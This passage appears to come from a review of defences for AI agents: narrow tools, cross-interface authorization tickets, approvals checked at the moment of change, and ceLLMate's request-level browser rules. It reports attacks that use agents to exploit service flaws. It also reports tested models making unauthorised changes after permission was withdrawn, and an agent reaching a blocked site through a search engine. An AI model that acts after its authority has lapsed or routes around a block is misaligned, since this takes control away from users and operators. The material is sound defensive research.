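| One per documented operation | 42 | 46 | 89% |
| One per task | 40 | 42 | 82% |
| One that takes plain language | 17 | 23 | 41% |

With one tool per task, the agent completed all 40 attacks that the script could complete. The other four failed because the tools lacked an operation or input that the attack needed. Codex also completed 40, and Grok Build completed 38. Grok Build failed on two because it made malformed calls or abandoned them. It made similar mistakes in legitimate tasks, so its lower score doesn't show better judgement. The researchers tried each request five times and counted an attack as working if any attempt succeeded. This reflects what a persistent attacker could achieve, but an agent could refuse four of the five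 attempts and still get the same score as one that never refused.

The plain-language tool stopped 23 more attacks than one tool per task did, but it also removed 19 more legitimate workflows. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues looked at the 21 workflows that all three versions supported and the 17 corresponding attacks. Nine of those attacks worked through the plain-language tool, compared with 15 through one tool per task. In six of the eight attacks that failed through the plain-language tool, the server's model had chosen a suitable operation but lost the attacker's value while filling in the inputs. Narrow inputs can therefore stop some attacks without removing a function, and ordinary code could enforce them more dependably than a model.

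Narrow tools can't replace the service's own check on each object. Fifteen attacks broke rules about ownership, roles or the order of steps, and 14 of them worked even when each task had its own tool and trusted code supplied the caller's identity. A tool that retrieves an order must accept an order number, and another customer's number has the same format. As with hold numbers, the service must compare the owner in its own records with the caller on every request, whichever interface the request came through.

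The service also has to enforce the order of steps. crAPI, one of the practice applications, lets a customer get a refund without sending the item back. One attacker asked the agent only to submit the final change to the order's status. The agent looked up the order, started a return and then submitted the change, and the application paid the refund. When the researchers replayed only the submission, the application paid nothing. Each of the three calls was an ordinary shop operation, so a list of permitted tools would have allowed them all. The application should have confirmed that the item had been returned before it paid.

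Yang and colleagues chose the flaws and built the tools themselves, so 40 of 44 isn't an estimate for real services. It is still good evidence that a company should fix a known flaw even if requests now reach it through agents.

### One effect through five routes

An agent that operates a computer can often do the same thing in several ways. It can share a document by clicking in a window, typing a command, calling an API (a service's interface for other programs), running a script or using an MCP tool. A rule that covers only the window leaves the other four routes open. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose a guard that an action must pass before it changes anything, whichever of the five routes it takes.

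Developers start from the places where data changes and work backwards, mapping every route that leads there. Software then removes the guard from the map and tests whether any route still reaches the data, which would mean that the route bypasses the guard.

When a request arrives, the guard translates the click, command or call into a common description of its effect. The description has ten fields, including who is acting, on what, for which recipient and in what quantity. The guard checks it against the user's permission and, if they match, creates a single-use ticket that records the route r, the effect e and the current state s of the target. Just before the change, it translates the request again and reads the state again. It proceeds only if

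(r′, e′, s′) = (r, e, s)

and the permission is still valid. The service then returns a receipt. If the receipt gets lost, the agent has to treat the outcome as unknown, because assuming that a payment failed could lead it to pay twice.

The ticket specifies the route because two routes can have different defaults. A hotel's website might preselect a refundable rate while its API defaults to the cheapest. An agent that gets a ticket for the website and then switches to the API has to request a new ticket.

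Zhu and Wang defined 12 actions, such as deleting a message or granting access, with five routes each. They generated 1,732 scenarios and ran each through two versions of the software. All 3,464 runs ended as expected. In 960 runs the change went through directly, in 192 it went through after a new ticket, and in 2,312 the guard refused it. They also introduced 14 kinds of fault into each action, including expired permissions, repeated requests and lost receipts, and all 168 of those runs ended as expected.

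Their comparison with weaker designs is more informative. A guard on the window alone would have handled 576 of the 1,732 scenarios correctly, and one permission rule shared by all five routes would have handled 1,440. In 96 of the shared rule's 292 errors the route changed, in another 96 the target changed, and in the remaining 100 an agent read a confidential document by one route and sent it to an outsider by another. These last 100 are the most serious, since each step looks acceptable alone. The route changes matter least, because the user had permitted the effect in every case.

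Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the expected results, so a perfect score shows mainly that the software follows its design. The tests involved no live agent, and others can't repeat them because the researchers keep the code and records private. The guard also protects only the routes on the developers' list. A free-form command line doesn't fit this scheme, because nobody can list in advance what every command might change. The researchers recommend offering a limited set of commands instead or leaving the command line outside the protected system, but either choice would seriously restrict a coding agent.

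### A room that changes after approval

Suppose the user approves a €290 payment for hold h-48213 on room 12. Before the travel application sends the payment, a hotel employee moves the hold to room 7, a smaller room at the same price.

| What the guard compares | At approval | At execution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | Pay €290 for h-48213 | Pay €290 for h-48213 |
| Route | Hotel's API | Hotel's API |
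| Room under the hold | 12 | 7 |
| Version of the hold's record | 3 | 4 |

The request is identical, so a check on its text or sender would pass. Zhu and Wang's guard would detect the new room and version and refuse. But the agent could then request a new ticket, which would record room 7. If the user's permission specifies only h-48213, the new ticket is valid and the user pays for a room they never agreed to. To prevent this, the permission itself has to specify room 12.

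Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, deals with this by tying each approval to the facts it depends on. At the moment of the change, a single approval a has to meet every condition c:

∃a ∀c: a meets c.

Checking each condition separately is weaker than checking that a single approval meets them all. Suppose the user approved rooms 7 and 12, then withdrew the approval for room 7. If the current room is 7 and the service checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval names the current room, both checks pass, although neither approval permits the payment.

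Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published flaws of this kind, all since fixed, in the code editor Cursor and the agents OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the user couldn't see. In the other five, an approval still counted after the thing approved had changed. OpenClaw, for example, would run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. These flaws are examples of how approvals fail, but 13 of the 17 were in OpenClaw, so they can't be used to estimate how often approvals fail.

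#### What agents do when permission changes

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would detect such changes themselves. Five models had instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Mid-task, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. Each model had 36 such runs with no announcement, 36 with a notice and 36 with a tool for checking the current status.

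Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised change in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run and Sonnet in none, so these models mostly followed the rule when they knew it applied. Two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5-7B, still made 10 and 15 unauthorised changes after a notice, though Qwen had often sent the change before the notice could arrive. The status tool helped only agents that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it in 34 runs and made two unauthorised changes, while Sonnet checked it in 12 and made 22.

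Even an agent that always checks for permission can act without it, because the owner may withdraw permission between the check and the action. The service can prevent this by checking permission and making the change in one indivisible step. In coding tasks, three leading models prepared software for release after the owner had silently withdrawn permission. A publishing service that checked only for changes to the code published all 12 releases, while one that also checked permission published none. A refusal at the last step need not end the task if the agent has another permitted option. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agent published to a test site instead, as its instructions allowed.

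Strict checks can also refuse changes that the user wanted. When 16 requests to change the same record arrived at once, only one succeeded, because it made the version in the others out of date. All five models also grouped two changes into one message for approval, and the first change then invalidated the approval of the second. The user would have to approve the second change again, which adds to the prompts that people already approve without reading. A service can reduce this problem by tying an approval to the facts that matter, such as the room and price, instead of the whole record.

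#### Prices that change on a web page

Browser agents have the same problem when a page changes between the time they read it and the time they click. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on such pages in *Atomicity for Agents*. In one case, the agent was allowed to buy a ticket for at most $600. It saw a price of $500, but the price had risen to $700 by the time it clicked "buy". All ten agents failed on at least one kind of change.

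The researchers' remedy watches the page while the agent plans and cancels the click if anything relevant has changed. This shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second, but the page can still change within it. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tested three defences for agents that use tools on a benchmark of 66 tasks. Together, the defences modestly lowered the share of runs with such a gap, from 12 to 8 percent. A shop could close the gap completely by accepting a maximum price with the order and comparing it with the real price when it takes the payment.

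### Rules on requests instead of clicks

Most shops don't offer that option. A browser agent uses websites where the user is already logged in, so its requests carry all of the user's rights. Meng, Feng and colleagues built ceLLMate (*CELLMATE*, 2025) to give the agent fewer rights than the user.

The researchers rejected rules about clicks because the same click can open an email on one screen and delete it on another. CaMeL's plans have the same weakness here because they rely on tools whose names show what they do. Blocking particular steps also failed in a preliminary test. When the researchers stopped an agent from opening Hacker News directly, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

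ceLLMate applies its rules to the browser's HTTP requests instead. To interpret them, it relies on an "agent sitemap", a list in which the website's developers match requests to actions. They or another trusted party also write rules for those actions. For the Lisbon booking, the list and the rules might look like this.

| Request to the hotel's website | Action | Rule for this task |
| --- | --- | --- |
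| GET /rooms | View rooms | Allow |
| POST /bookings | Book a room | Allow once, if the total is at most €290 |
| POST /account/email | Change the account's email address | Refuse |

A model selects the rules from the user's request without seeing any web page, so planted text can't influence the choice. The user confirms the selection, and a browser extension then applies the rules to every request the browser sends. The booking rule needs the word "once" because an agent with only a price limit could book two rooms at €280 each. ceLLMate can prevent this by counting requests.

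Meng and colleagues tested whether models could choose the right rules for 209 shopping, travel and software-project tasks. Three models chose exactly the right set in at least 94 percent of the tasks in each category. They did worse when they also had to fill in values such as a spending limit, getting both right in 26 to 31 of 32 shopping tasks. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping cart. A confirmation screen might catch such mistakes, but only if the user reads it.

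The researchers tested ceLLMate's enforcement by assuming that an attacker had taken over the agent completely. They scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, including deleting a project and adding the attacker's access key, while the active rules allowed only reading and writing issues. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Every script attempted something the rules forbade, so the test shows that the blocking works but not that the rules are sufficient. For example, an attacker could still put a stolen password in a comment, which the rules permitted.

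Visiting 11 pages took 13.93 seconds without the extension, 14.94 seconds (7.25 percent longer) with the extension and a list of 100 requests, and 16.02 seconds (15 percent longer) with a list of 300. An agent usually spends much longer waiting for its model.

Some actions don't appear clearly in an HTTP request. Many websites send live updates over WebSockets, a continuous connection whose messages often use a private format, and ceLLMate doesn't interpret these messages. Amazon's order request doesn't contain the total, so the extension has to read it from the page, where it may be out of date if the agent has just changed a quantity. The researchers slow the agent down to give the page time to update, whereas Amazon's own server could use the current total.

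ceLLMate also controls only the browser. A coding agent can open a network connection from the command line, and the operating system sees little more than a numerical address and a port, so downloading a package looks much like sending out stolen files. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that blocks every outside connection except those through its own proxy, which then checks the method, web address and content of each request. Villa and Tan (2026), in *Prismata*, address another gap, since ceLLMate doesn't limit what the agent reads. Their system labels parts of a page by how far the agent should trust them and hides or restricts the rest, and it substantially reduced the success of published attacks.

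The website still can't rely on ceLLMate for its own protection, because a malicious user of the kind Yang and colleagues studied would turn the extension off. It needs its own checks to protect its other customers from any user or agent, since the browser's rules only protect the user from a misled agent.

### Assumptions, delays and lost work

| Approach | What has to be true | Delay | Effect on legitimate work | What the tests leave out |
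| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow tools (Yang and colleagues) | The tools accept nothing an attack needs, or the service checks it | Not measured | 4 to 27 of 50 workflows unavailable | Planted text; agents with extra security instructions |
| Tickets for each route (Zhu and Wang) | The list of routes is complete and each translation is accurate | Not measured | Not measured | Live agents and real applications |
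| Approvals checked at the change (Santos-Grueiro) | The rules name every relevant fact and no change avoids the check | Under 1 millisecond more than a simpler check | No refusals in the service runs where nothing changed | Service outages; how often permissions change in practice |
| Rules on HTTP requests (Meng and colleagues) | The website's list is accurate and no other extension interferes | 7.25 to 15% on page visits | Not measured with a working agent | Misuse of permitted actions; attacks on sites other than GitLab |

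The two delay figures measure different things, but neither delay is likely to deter anyone. Upkeep will be a greater burden. Whenever a website adds a way to change data, someone has to add it to ceLLMate's list or to Zhu and Wang's map of routes. Any route they forget remains unguarded. The tests give little indication of how often that would happen, because the researchers tested each guard against a list they had made themselves. Meng and colleagues listed 51 GitLab functions by hand, and they expect tools to generate much of this kind of list from a website's code.

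There is less evidence on whether these defences preserve usefulness than on whether they block attacks. Yang and colleagues' plain-language tool would look like a strong defence if they had reported only the attack results, and a guard whose tests include no ordinary tasks could look strong for the same reason.
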